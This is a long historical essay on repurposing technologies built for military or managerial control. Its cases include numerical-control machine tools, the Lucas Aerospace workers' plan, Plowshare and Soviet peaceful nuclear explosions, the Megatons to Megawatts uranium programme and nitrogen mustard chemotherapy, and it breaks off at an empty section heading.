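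The pressure to work harder, the division between people who planned and people who obeyed, and the rivalry that individual bonuses created among workers all persisted under the new purpose. Bogdanov had predicted most of this before the revolution from the design of the system alone. Some benefits persisted too, since many people who had never worked in industry learned a trade quickly.

Turning the technique back to its first use would have been easy, because managers had never stopped using it to get more work out of people while others controlled the benefit. Removing it was harder, since piece-work and centrally set norms continued after Stalin's purges destroyed Gastev and his institute in 1938. The government founded a new labour research institute in 1955, and two years later a state committee instructed officials to use the methods of Gastev's institute.

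## Automatic machine tools and the Lucas Aerospace workers' plan

Taylor wanted to move knowledge of metal-cutting from the machinist to the planning office, but machinists kept much of it because somebody still had to operate the machine. After the Second World War, American engineers found two ways to make the machine operate itself. One used a recording of a skilled worker's movements, and the other used instructions written in an office. Industry adopted the written instructions, either because they cut metal better or because they gave managers more control. The reason matters for redirection because, if managers chose the design to control workers, a later owner with other aims still gets that design.

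### Two ways to make a tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. The machinist moves the cutter with cranks and levers, and judges by eye, ear and touch how the cut is going. Factories mostly use these machines to make small batches of many different parts, so an automatic one has to switch easily between parts. By the mid-1940s, engineers knew from wartime work on controlling guns how to make a motor follow electrical signals accurately. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), the harder problem was getting the right instructions onto a tape.

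General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms solved it in 1946 and 1947 with record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back repeated the movements to make more of the same part. Noble (2011, first published 1984) reports in *Forces of Production* that GE's version was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. The machinist could correct mistakes while making the tape, and could stop recording while he measured the part or read the blueprint.

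In numerical control, a programmer in an office describes the part on the blueprint mathematically and works out the cutter's path along up to five axes, the directions in which the machine can move or turn. He then breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of separate instructions and records them on tape in a numerical code. He has to anticipate everything that a machinist would have noticed and dealt with during the cut.

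Noble compares record-playback to the later player pianos, which reproduced a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards that someone had prepared from a drawing. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, saw the record-playback lathe and put it in his first novel, *Player Piano*.

The inventors of record-playback promoted it as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists, so that lower-paid operators could do the rest. They weren't trying to protect the machinist's trade, but the technique gave skilled workers a lasting place in production because every new or changed part needed a new recording. In a 1968 study of British factories cited by Noble, Erik Christenson, a consultant with the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists had kept their old pay and their control of the job only where firms used record-playback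 or another manual programming method. This evidence is slight, however, because Christenson found just six record-playback machines.

### What the Air Force paid for

Numerical control grew out of helicopter manufacturing. John Parsons, who made rotor blades in Michigan, was using a computer to calculate where to drill holes along a curve when he realised that a computer might also position the drill. In 1949 he persuaded the US Air Force to fund the idea. He subcontracted most of the research to the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

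By 1959 the Air Force had spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control. At first hardly anyone else would pay for it, and by 1953 only one toolmaker, Giddings and Lewis, had invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specification for the machine tools it was stockpiling, and committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than a hundred numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories. The only complete one was still in the laboratory at MIT. The Air Force also paid the contractors to learn how to use the machines and so, as Noble puts it, created a market.

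The US Office of Technology Assessment similarly concluded, in *Programmable Automation Industries*, that military procurement programmes had helped to launch the numerical control industry. British experience suggests how much a military customer mattered. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s to develop automatic controls for machine tools. The market their backers expected did not appear, and the backers abandoned all of the early projects.

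The Air Force also influenced the design, because it wanted a programming language that could control five axes and work on any contractor's machines. MIT produced one called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), which met both requirements but needed a large computer and programmers with mathematical training. Many aircraft companies had simpler languages of their own and resisted APT until senior managers imposed it for the sake of their military contracts. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut small firms out of government work. Like the Californian tomato harvester, the technique favoured large users, in this case because the customer paying for it had no need to make it cheap.

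### Complicated parts or control

Noble accepts part of the straightforward technical explanation for numerical control's success. The new fighter aircraft had wing panels and engine blades with difficult curves. Cutting some of them required moving along four or five axes at once, which no machinist could do by hand, so the movements couldn't be recorded from a machinist's work. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and on the devices that hold the work and guide the cutter. The Air Force therefore had good reason to pay for it.

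But Noble says that a human machinist could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs. For these, record-playback needed no computer or programmer, and the management consultant John Diebold praised it as a way to automate even job shops, the small firms that make parts to order. Yet small firms never saw it. Gisholt, a toolmaker with its own version, dropped it after Giddings and Lewis bought the company. GE dealt only with toolmakers and did not advertise its system to the factories that might have used it.

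Noble's explanation is that managers cared more about control than about economy. In 1946, machinists at GE's works in Schenectady, New York, had led the biggest strike in the company's history. GE's engineers began the automation project soon afterwards without telling the union. Noble reports that one visitor to a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had worked on both systems told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, while numerical control put management in charge. At a plant in Connecticut, two managers gave Noble technical reasons why operators could not write even simple programs. After he had answered each reason, the managers admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

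This is good evidence that some managers wanted control, but it doesn't prove that record-playback failed for that reason. Much of it comes from interviews some thirty years later, and the same witnesses gave Noble other reasons. The demonstration equipment had about two hundred electronic tubes and was plainly unfinished. Visitors thought it too complicated for a shop floor, and it reproduced any error in the template and added new ones. A new machine with these faults might have failed even without any conflict between managers and machinists.

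But numerical control also had serious faults, and APT was unreliable for years. The Air Force kept paying until they were fixed, probably because it needed complicated parts. That need doesn't explain why nobody paid to improve the alternative for simpler work. The managers' wish for control is plausibly part of the reason.

*Forces of Production* had a polarized reception, according to a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both thought it too gloomy. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses and de-skills workers. Kuttner, the president of a tool-making company in Michigan, wrote that large aerospace firms owned fewer than 10 per cent of numerically controlled machines. He said that numerical control was used mostly in job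 shops, where its effect was the opposite of de-skilling.

This criticism applies more to Noble's account of managers' aims than to his account of the results. In his 1979 essay, Noble already reported that most of the expected de-skilling had not happened, and he thought Braverman tended to infer results from managers' intentions. Cutters wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood the work had to stand by the machine. Operators could change the programmed speed with dials, which they often set at 70 or 80 per cent, sometimes to get a good part and sometimes to control the pace of work. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials and then had trouble producing usable parts.

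### Who may change the program

At its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below operators of ordinary ones, reasoning that the tape now did the skilled work. The union won equal pay after a 28-day strike in 1965, but the new machines still broke down, stood idle and produced a lot of scrap. Noble writes that by 1968 a management study team had blamed the way the company had arranged the jobs, which treated the operators as incompetent button-pushers.

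That autumn GE began a trial called the Pilot Program, with seven lathes and 21 operators on three shifts. The operators had no foreman. They helped correct tapes, diagnose faults, inspect parts and schedule the work, and they received a 10 per cent bonus. GE hoped to get more out of its expensive machines and to soften the abolition of piecework, which it announced at about the same time. It also hoped to learn enough from the operators to need fewer of them later.

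In his earlier essay, Noble describes the results of what is evidently the same trial. Morale improved, and absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap all fell. He gives no figures, and the bonus may account for some of the improvement. The company ended the trial after a few years. It said the union wanted to extend the arrangement to other areas and plants, and that paying the bonus there would cost too much. A union official who had been one of the trial's keenest supporters said the company was losing control over the workforce.

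A comparison with Norway is more informative because it separates the machine from the way a factory runs it. In 1978 Noble visited a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, which had about as many employees as the Lynn plant and made similar products. Both used a newer type of numerical control, in which a small computer at the machine stores the program and makes it easy to edit. GE did not allow operators at Lynn to edit programs and often locked the controls, whereas the operators at Kongsberg did all the editing. They added, removed or reordered operations, and sometimes changed the whole structure of a program. When they were satisfied, they pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which a programmer approved and filed. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind, because "the operator knows best".

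The Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union had worked for years to get this. In 1971 it hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems without the employers. The research led to textbooks for shop stewards, the workers who represent their colleagues to management, and then to formal "data agreements" that gave the union a right to take part in decisions about technology. At Kongsberg, a former assembly worker became "data shop steward". He examined each new system for features that could measure individual workers or monitor the shop floor, and according to Noble, every system had some.

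Noble warns that Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. It had a powerful union, a close working-class community and helpful laws, and most factories couldn't easily copy it. But Kongsberg shows that a rule about who may change the program can transform an operator's job while the machine stays the same.

In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Maryellen Kelley asks how workplaces that let blue-collar workers take on programming differ from those that don't. That both kinds exist is evidence that programmable machines do not determine who writes the programs. Kuttner's description of job shops suggests that size is one reason for the difference, since a small firm may not have a separate programming office to protect.

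### The Lucas plan

The workers at Kongsberg had gained control over their machines but went on making weapons. At Lucas Aerospace, a British company that made aircraft components, shop stewards wanted to change the product as well. The company had announced that it would cut thousands of jobs as it reorganised to meet foreign competition and technical change. In January 1976 the stewards responded with an alternative plan, which argued that the state should support developing socially useful products instead of buying more arms, and that the employees had a right to make such products.

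The stewards had formed the Combine, a committee of representatives from the company's different factories and unions. They asked outside experts what a workforce like theirs could make, but received few useful answers. They then asked their own members what skills and machines each factory had, and what it ought to be making. The resulting plan contained over 150 product designs, as well as market analyses, economic arguments and training programmes.

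One proposal was for heat pumps. A heat pump uses heat from the air or ground outside a building to evaporate a fluid. It then compresses the vapour, which becomes hotter and releases heat indoors as it turns back into liquid. Heat pumps need compressors, valves and accurate controls, which were all familiar work for aircraft engineers.

The plan also included a hybrid car, with a small petrol engine, batteries and an electric motor. An ordinary car engine wastes fuel because it speeds up and slows down with the traffic. In the hybrid, the engine could run steadily at an efficient speed and charge the batteries, while the motor handled the changes in speed. Another design was a light vehicle that could travel on both roads and railways. Its rubber tyres would grip better than steel wheels and let it climb steeper slopes, so engineers could build a railway through hilly country with fewer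 cuttings and tunnels.

The neutrality thesis looks right for machines and skills. The same machinist can use the same milling machine to cut a part for a heat pump or a bomber. But people in an arms factory also learn to work in ways that suit its customer. The toolmakers who competed for Air Force money had cared about performance and hardly at all about cost, which matters a great deal to a household choosing a heating system. The stewards saw part of this problem and proposed retraining, as well as teams that would combine the shop floor's practical knowledge with the designers' theory. But they also relied on state support, so the factories might have gone on depending on the government much as they had when they made arms.

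The company's managers were hostile to the plan and did not adopt it. They preferred to keep to the aerospace business they knew, and they would not negotiate with the Combine, which was outside the company's usual bargaining with each union. An aerospace firm may reasonably doubt that it can sell buses, but accepting the plan would also have given shop stewards a say in what the company made, a much larger concession than the one GE withdrew at Lynn. In 1981 Lucas in effect dismissed Mike Cooley, a senior designer and a leading activist behind the plan, allegedly for spending too much time on union business.

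Supporters of the plan had to build prototypes outside the company. Engineers at North East London Polytechnic, for example, built and demonstrated a road-rail bus, but Lucas did not take it up. The plan also included hybrid cars, heat pumps and wind turbines, which other companies now sell in large numbers. The workers were therefore right about what was technically possible, though this doesn't show whether Lucas's factories could have made these products in the 1970s at a price people would pay.

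In 1982 Cooley helped found the Greater London Enterprise Board, which invested in London firms to create jobs. The city council gave it about £30 million a year for its first two years, so it had the money and official backing that the Combine had lacked. That backing ended in 1986, when the national government abolished the council.

### A lathe designed around its operator

Cooley had seen computers replace the drawing board in his own trade, and he thought they were doing to designers what numerical control was meant to do to machinists. His 1980 book *Architect or Bee?* argued for what he called human-centred systems, which preserve or improve their users' skills. Cooley was a visiting professor at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, where the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock worked on a lathe based on the same idea.

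The operator of this lathe writes the program at the machine. He decides the order of the cuts and makes the first part, while the computer calculates the geometry and stores the program for the rest of the batch. The computer can suggest a cutting speed, but the operator can choose another. This restores what record-playback had offered the machinist, without limiting him to shapes he could cut by hand.

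The motors and cutting tools could stay much as they were, but Rosenbrock and his colleagues had to redesign the controls and software, because the usual ones were designed on the assumption that somebody other than the operator had already made the decisions. Feenberg's idea of ambivalence predicts that a new purpose will need a new design, as it did here.

Kongsberg is a partial counterexample, because its operators gained much of the same control over standard machines. But programmers still did most of the APT work for complicated aircraft parts, because the language was too difficult for occasional use. An agreement can stop managers from locking a control panel, but it can't make programs easier to write. A well-designed lathe, however, doesn't help an operator whose employer refuses to buy it, and the designers of Rosenbrock's machine couldn't control that.

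### What came with the machines

All the attempts to give operators more control kept the lathes, the motors and the stored program. The Lucas stewards would have kept whole factories, the people who worked in them and most of what those people knew.

The machine tool cases mainly required changes to how work was organised. GE removed the foreman and widened the operators' jobs, and the Norwegian union gained training and the right to edit programs. Only Rosenbrock's lathe required redesigning the machine. The Lucas plan required much more, including new products, customers, retraining, and either managers' agreement or a way to overrule them.

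Some effects of the original purpose persisted. New systems still arrived at Kongsberg with ways to monitor workers, even though the union there had a recognised right to object. The Air Force had been willing to pay for expensive, complex systems, and that expense and complexity burdened civilian users for years, until cheaper computer memory made simpler controls affordable for small shops. Nobody knows which practices from arms production would have survived at Lucas, because the company never tried the plan.

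Managers can easily take control of a machine back from its operators. Noble reports that in the early 1980s General Numeric advertised its controls to small shops as simple for operators to program, but told managers of large firms that they could lock operators out of the same controls and send programs from a central computer. At one GE site, an operator caught with a key to the controls faced immediate dismissal. Taking control from the operator of a lathe like Rosenbrock's would be harder, because the owner would have to replace the software or buy another machine. Making civilian products would not have prevented Lucas from returning to weapons, because the general-purpose machines that made the plan possible would have made it just as easy for the company to accept the next military order.

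## Nuclear explosives for civil engineering

The shop stewards at Lucas wanted to use arms factories for something other than arms. American and Soviet weapons scientists, more boldly, wanted to use nuclear explosives themselves for civilian work. They hoped to dig canals and harbours, release gas trapped in solid rock, and close gas wells that had gone out of control.

President Dwight Eisenhower had encouraged such hopes in 1953, when he told the United Nations that atomic material should go to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace". This is close to the neutrality thesis applied to the bomb, and it turned out to be roughly true of the uranium in a warhead but not of the explosion.

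### Craters for canals and harbours

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, set up Project Plowshare in 1957 and named it after the biblical promise that nations would beat their swords into ploughshares. The main attraction was cheap energy. According to Nordyke (1996), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, thermonuclear explosives, which fuse light atoms as well as splitting heavy ones, were expected to cut the cost and radioactivity of an explosion of a given size about tenfold. The size, or yield, is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen kilotons.

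The Commission carried out 27 tests with 35 explosives between December 1961 and May 1973, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. Sixteen tests were for developing devices and ways to place them, so the Commission ran more tests to alter the explosive than to try out uses for it.

The depth of the explosion determined what it could do. To dig a hole, engineers had to bury the explosive shallow enough to throw the earth out, which also released some of the radioactive material. To break rock underground, they buried it deep enough for the ground to hold everything in, though this did not always work. The designers of Gnome, the first Plowshare test, expected a bed of salt in New Mexico to contain the three-kiloton explosion. Physics Today reports that a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft within minutes, and that officials had to close a road and wash down cars.

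The biggest digging experiment was Sedan, on 6 July 1962, which tested whether nuclear explosives could excavate harbours and canals. Engineers exploded a 104-kiloton device 194 metres down in loose sediment at the Nevada Test Site. The explosion threw out 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 400 metres wide and 100 metres deep. It succeeded in moving earth quickly, but it also put a large amount of radioactive material into the air. In the same year the Commission gave up a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska with five explosives totalling 280 kilotons.

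Work then concentrated on replacing the Panama Canal with one at sea level, which would need no locks. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, fallout predictions implied that people would have to leave 16,000 square kilometres during construction and for several months afterwards. Weapons designers used nine tests to develop explosives that produced much less radioactive debris, but they couldn't eliminate it, and by the early 1970s it was clear that the public would not accept any.

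Even without this problem, Sedan had shown only that a single explosion could make a crater. A canal needs a long line of craters with stable sides, through whatever rock lies on the route. In 1968 the Commission set off five small explosives in a row in Nevada to see how the craters would join, but it never tried anything near the size of a canal. The official *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concluded that the programme had not demonstrated that large excavations were technically or economically feasible. Soviet engineers also had a discouraging result in 1971, when the sides of a trial crater on the route of a planned canal in northern Russia slumped.

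### Gas that nobody would buy

Some natural gas lies in rock so dense that it hardly flows into a well. A deep nuclear explosion makes a cavity and cracks the rock around it. The roof of the cavity then falls in, leaving a tall column of rubble that the gas can flow into.

The Commission and the El Paso Natural Gas Company tried this on 10 December 1967 in a test called Gasbuggy. They exploded a 29-kiloton device nearly 1,300 metres down in shale near Farmington, New Mexico. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history, *The Plowshare Program*, reports that the column was 335 feet high and almost 165 feet across, and that gas production increased six to eight times.

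But the gas now contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium behaves chemically like ordinary hydrogen, so it becomes part of the gas and is hard to remove. A fact sheet from the Nevada test site, NNSS (2023), maintains that the gas experiments released no radioactivity because the rock trapped it all. That may be true of the explosions, but the purpose of the work was to bring the gas to the surface, and the tritium would come up with it.

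Weapons designers reduced the tritium too. For Rio Blanco, the last gas test, in 1973, they made a narrow device that produced very little tritium, and used three in one hole. Nordyke reports that the gas would have added less than 1 per cent to the radiation people receive from natural sources. Americans still did not want a radioactive product, and local opponents worried about waste gas being burned at the wells.

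The costs were also discouraging. By 1974 the gas experiments had cost about $82 million, and the U.S. Department of Energy estimates that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. Most industries lose money on their first three experiments, so this is a harsh way to judge a new method. But nuclear gas production could matter to the economy only if companies set off explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to crack the rock with high-pressure fluid instead of nuclear explosives. The government wound the programme down and formally ended it in 1977.

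### The Soviet programme and the Urtabulak well

The Soviet Union at first condemned the idea. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, its chief delegate called Plowshare a cover for continuing weapons tests. In 1965 the Soviet Union began a much larger programme of its own, which carried out 122 explosions by 1988. The most common use was mapping the Earth's crust, for which geologists set off 39 explosions and recorded how the shock waves travelled. Another 25 explosions hollowed out chambers in salt to store the liquid hydrocarbons that come up with natural gas.

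The most successful use began with an emergency. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well in the Urtabulak gas field in Uzbekistan. The well burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St Petersburg. Attempts to cap it at the surface pushed gas into nearby wells, because the lowest thousand metres of pipe had no cement around them. The gas was also poisonous, which made the work dangerous.

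In 1966 engineers drilled a second hole at a slant to pass close to the burning well in a thick bed of clay about 1,500 metres down. They couldn't be sure where the well ran at that depth, but they estimated from acoustic and electromagnetic measurements that the two holes were 35 metres apart at their closest, give or take ten. On 30 September they exploded a 30-kiloton device in the new hole. The explosion squeezed the clay and pinched the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

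Soviet engineers used the method on four more wells and succeeded with three, although gas kept flowing from one of these for a week. The last attempt, in 1981, failed, possibly because they had the well's position wrong. The Russian atomic energy ministry says surveys found no unusual radioactivity on the surface at any of the five sites. Nordyke thinks ordinary American drilling techniques might also have closed the wells. Even so, Urtabulak is the strongest case for peaceful nuclear explosions, because one explosion solved the whole problem and nobody had to sell or live with anything that came out of the hole.

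The storage chambers did worse because people had to keep using them. Engineers made fifteen near Astrakhan between 1980 and 1984. Six stood empty, and by 1987 the pressure of the surrounding salt had begun to close them. Five filled with water, which can dissolve the radioactive material left in the bottom. Russian specialists reported that none of this water had reached the surface, but another published account described radioactive springs.

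Nordyke worked at Livermore, the laboratory that had run the American programme, and relied heavily on figures from the Russian ministry, which had released only a small part of its data. His favourable view of several Soviet uses is therefore hard to check. He is persuasive about the main weakness of peaceful explosions, a point he credits to James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1971. The explosions could matter economically only if a country used them at a great many sites, and each site might leak radioactivity.

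### Why nobody could tell the device from a weapon

The explosives came from the weapons laboratories, and their designs were too similar to weapons for the Commission to publish. In 1957 it decided to run the whole programme at the "Secret" level, because it would eventually have to supply the devices to private industry. A gas company could pay for the well and own the gas, but the state had to keep control of the explosive. The technique is therefore a good example of what Winner describes as systems that need a certain social order.

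Some of the devices became more specialised. They were made narrow enough to fit in a gas well, or designed to reduce fallout further than a military would need. But designers explode a nuclear device partly to find out whether their ideas work, and they can use the results in the next weapon, although an inspector might judge the device itself too awkward to use as one. Even without instruments beside the hole, they may learn enough from the debris.

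When American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on weapons tests in 1958, they struggled with how to allow peaceful nuclear explosions without helping weapons development. The United States suggested that each country put a stock of existing devices under international guard before the ban began, and use only those for peaceful work. Nobody would then learn anything new, but Plowshare would have to do without the cleaner explosives its engineers needed. The alternative was to allow new devices but let the other side examine them and their full drawings. This would remove the military advantage by giving the designs to a rival. Edward Teller, the physicist who was Plowshare's most energetic promoter, had cited such inspections to Congress as a reason to oppose a test ban. The United States nevertheless accepted full disclosure in 1961, but the talks ended the following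 January without a treaty.

### Four treaties and an Indian test

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited any nuclear explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border. American officials decided they could still make small craters in Nevada, but the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, admitted that digging a canal through a small country would require changing the treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make them "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a country can't avoid the ban by saying its device is for excavation. Some governments, including those of India, Brazil and Argentina, objected that this would deprive them of a useful technology. Under Article V, the nuclear powers therefore promised to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available to other countries without discrimination. In practice, the nuclear powers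 would carry out the explosions and keep control of the devices. American officials studied a canal across southern Thailand with the Thai government, among other projects, but nobody carried out an explosion under Article V.

India did not sign the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the understanding that its use would be peaceful. India could say it had kept its word, but its scientists now knew how to make a nuclear bomb. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries began to agree on common restrictions on what they would sell. In 1998 India tested devices it openly described as weapons.

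The United States and the Soviet Union had a different problem, since both already had weapons and wanted to limit their tests. In 1974 they agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Soviet negotiators wanted a higher limit for peaceful explosions to dig their canal, while the Americans, who had lost interest in Plowshare, insisted on the same limit for both. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 set the limit at 150 kilotons for each device. It allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, but if a group exceeded 150, the other side could send observers to measure each explosion. The two governments had stopped trying to distinguish peaceful devices from weapons and put the same limit on both. Neither carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to require observers.

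This solution worked only while weapons tests were legal. Under a complete ban, even one small peaceful explosion would give a country information that the others had agreed to do without. When negotiations on a complete ban resumed in 1977, the Soviet delegate Igor Morokhov privately suggested that each country use the other's devices, or that they build them together. The Americans showed little interest. Within two weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a ban lasted, but those talks also failed.

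In the final round of negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China insisted on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions until June 1996. The treaty, which governments signed that September, prohibits every nuclear explosion. A later conference may consider allowing peaceful ones, but only if no member objects. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, nobody has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since the Soviet Union did in September 1988.

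### Warheads into reactor fuel

In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993. The last shipment reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, by which time Russia had converted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials in *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013).

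Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that proportion. Russian weapons uranium contained 90 per cent, while most power stations use fuel with 4 or 5 per cent, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, describes the conversion. Russian workers cut the metal parts into shavings, turned these into an oxide, purified it and converted it into a gas. They then mixed it with a stream of gas that contained only 1.5 per cent uranium-235. One tonne of weapons uranium needed 29.5 tonnes of this weaker material, and made 30.5 tonnes of fuel:

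(1 × 90% + 29.5 × 1.5%) ÷ 30.5 = (0.90 + 0.44) ÷ 30.5 ≈ 4.4%

At this ratio, 500 tonnes of weapons uranium should make 15,250 tonnes of fuel. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* gives the actual total as 15,259 tonnes. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by Centrus, the successor to the American company that bought the fuel, gives it as more than 14,000 tonnes.

Natural uranium would have been simpler to mix in, but weapons uranium also contains a lot of uranium-234, which fuel standards restrict. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explained in *Options for Expanding Conversion of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2010), Russia diluted the uranium-234 as well by making the blending material from the waste of earlier enrichment, which contained very little of it. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, Russia is believed to have spent as much enrichment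 effort on the blending material as it would have needed to make the same fuel from natural uranium. The conversion therefore saved mined uranium but probably little or no enrichment, and its main benefit was eliminating the weapons uranium.

The fuel also had a ready market, unlike gas produced with nuclear explosives. Over the life of the $8 billion programme, it met about a third of American demand for enrichment, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). It was ordinary reactor fuel, so power companies did not have to persuade anyone to accept a new source of radioactivity.

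Verification was also much easier. American inspectors started with the metal shavings, so they did not need to see the shape of a weapon component. They measured the enrichment, sealed the containers and monitored the pipes where the gases mixed. Russian inspectors could visit the American factories that made the fuel. Each government could confirm what had happened to the uranium without learning how the other built its bombs. Diplomats in 1958 had been unable to arrange this for explosions.

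### Turning the uranium back

Plowshare carried over the explosive, the laboratories that designed it and the secrecy around it, while the uranium agreement carried over only the material. Plowshare's designers reduced fallout and tritium and changed the shape of the device, but they could not remove the nuclear explosion because it did the digging. The Russian workers who diluted the uranium removed the property that made it useful in a bomb.

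Nordyke counts more than 100 places in Russia where people will have to restrict and monitor activity forever because of the explosions. Radioactive gas escaped at 26 Soviet sites, mostly when engineers drilled back into a cavity or put it to use. The United States has far fewer places that need such care, and *Plowshare and Vela Uniform* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021) lists those that the department's Office of Legacy Management still looks after. The converted uranium, once used as reactor fuel, also became radioactive waste containing some plutonium, although power stations would have produced similar waste from any other fuel.

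A state can easily turn a peaceful nuclear explosive back into a weapon, since it already has the device and the people who understand it. Diluted uranium is harder to turn back, because somebody has to enrich it again in a plant that few countries own. It needs considerably less enrichment than natural uranium, though, because it contains only about 22 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, compared with about 140 in natural uranium. Once a reactor has used the diluted uranium as fuel, most of the uranium-235 is gone too. Russia could more easily have made new warheads from its large remaining stocks of weapons uranium, which the agreement did not cover.

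## Nitrogen mustard and a drug-design model

Doctors turned nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon, into a cancer drug. They could not remove the property that made it a poison, because the same property made it a medicine, whereas Russian workers could dilute weapons uranium until it lost the property that made it useful in a bomb. Drug designers now have the opposite problem, because the artificial intelligence predictions they use to avoid poisonous molecules could also help somebody find them.

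### How nitrogen mustard kills cells

DNA has two long strands, each a sequence of chemical units called bases. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands and copies both. A nitrogen mustard molecule has two reactive arms. One attaches to a base called guanine, and the other can then attach to a guanine on the opposite strand, linking the strands. *Evolution of Cancer Pharmacological Treatments at the Turn of the Third Millennium*, a review of cancer drugs, identifies these links as the reason the drug kills cells. A cell that can't separate the strands can't copy its DNA, and it dies.

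A cell that seldom divides has more time to repair the link before it copies its DNA. The cells most at risk are those that divide often, such as the bone marrow cells that make blood, and lymphocytes, the white blood cells that help fight infection. Because lymphoma is a cancer of lymphocytes, the same chemical reaction that can deplete a healthy soldier's white blood cells can also shrink a lymphoma patient's tumours.

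Doctors saw this damage decades before anyone understood it. Mustard gas, which contains sulphur instead of nitrogen, was one of the deadliest chemical weapons of the First World War. Edward Krumbhaar, a medical officer with the American forces in France, studied its victims with his wife Helen. They found depleted bone marrow and shrunken lymph nodes, according to *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*. Chemists later developed the nitrogen mustards as possible weapons, but *Serendipity in Neuro-Oncology* states that nobody ever used them that way.

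### The first patient at Yale

When the United States entered the Second World War, its government thought an enemy might use gas again. The Yale pathologist Milton Winternitz argued for more research into how such gases affect the body, and in 1942 the government gave Yale a contract to do it (Hektoen International, 2020). The pharmacologists Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman took on the work. Mustard gas blisters the skin and was dangerous to handle in a laboratory, so they studied nitrogen mustards, which they could keep as liquids and inject. These destroyed bone marrow, lymphocytes and the lining of the gut, all of which renew quickly.

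Goodman and Gilman then tried the chemical on animals with lymphoid tumours, and the tumours shrank markedly. With the surgeon Gustaf Lindskog, they next treated a man whose advanced lymphosarcoma (an old name for some kinds of lymphoma) no longer responded to radiation. *Evolution of Medical Approaches and Prominent Therapies in Breast Cancer* calls this the first documented case of intravenous chemotherapy.

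Medical papers identify the patient only as JD. *The Birth of Chemotherapy at Yale* (Christakis, 2011) describes how two Yale surgeons, John Fenn and Robert Udelsman, found his hospital chart almost seventy years after his treatment. JD's tumours disappeared after ten days, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Cancer fighter got its start at Yale New Haven Hospital*, but *Immunotherapy*, a recent review, notes that the remission lasted only a few weeks. Further treatment did little, and Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pioneers in chemotherapy* reports that he died on 1 December, his 96th day in hospital.

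The drug came from planned research into a weapon, which gave Goodman and Gilman their money, their material and their reason to look at lymphocytes at all. A popular account traces the discovery to an accident in December 1943, a year after JD died. German bombers hit the John Harvey, an American ship carrying mustard bombs, in the Italian port of Bari, and doctors found the same damage to marrow and white blood cells in people exposed to the poison.

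It also imposed military secrecy on them. They could not publish JD's case until 1946, so for nearly four years doctors outside the programme could not learn that an injection could shrink a lymphoma. *Nitrogen mustard therapy* (Goodman, Wintrobe and colleagues, 1946) described the treatment of 67 patients with Hodgkin's disease, lymphosarcoma and leukaemia. Most were in the late stages and had already had X-ray treatment, according to Hektoen International, and several improved dramatically. The remissions were mostly short, however, and the dose that shrank a tumour was not far below the dose that dangerously damaged the marrow.

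The report had no comparison group. Advanced tumours that have stopped responding to radiation rarely shrink on their own, so the report was good evidence that the drug shrank them, but much weaker evidence that it helped patients live longer.

### What the doctors changed

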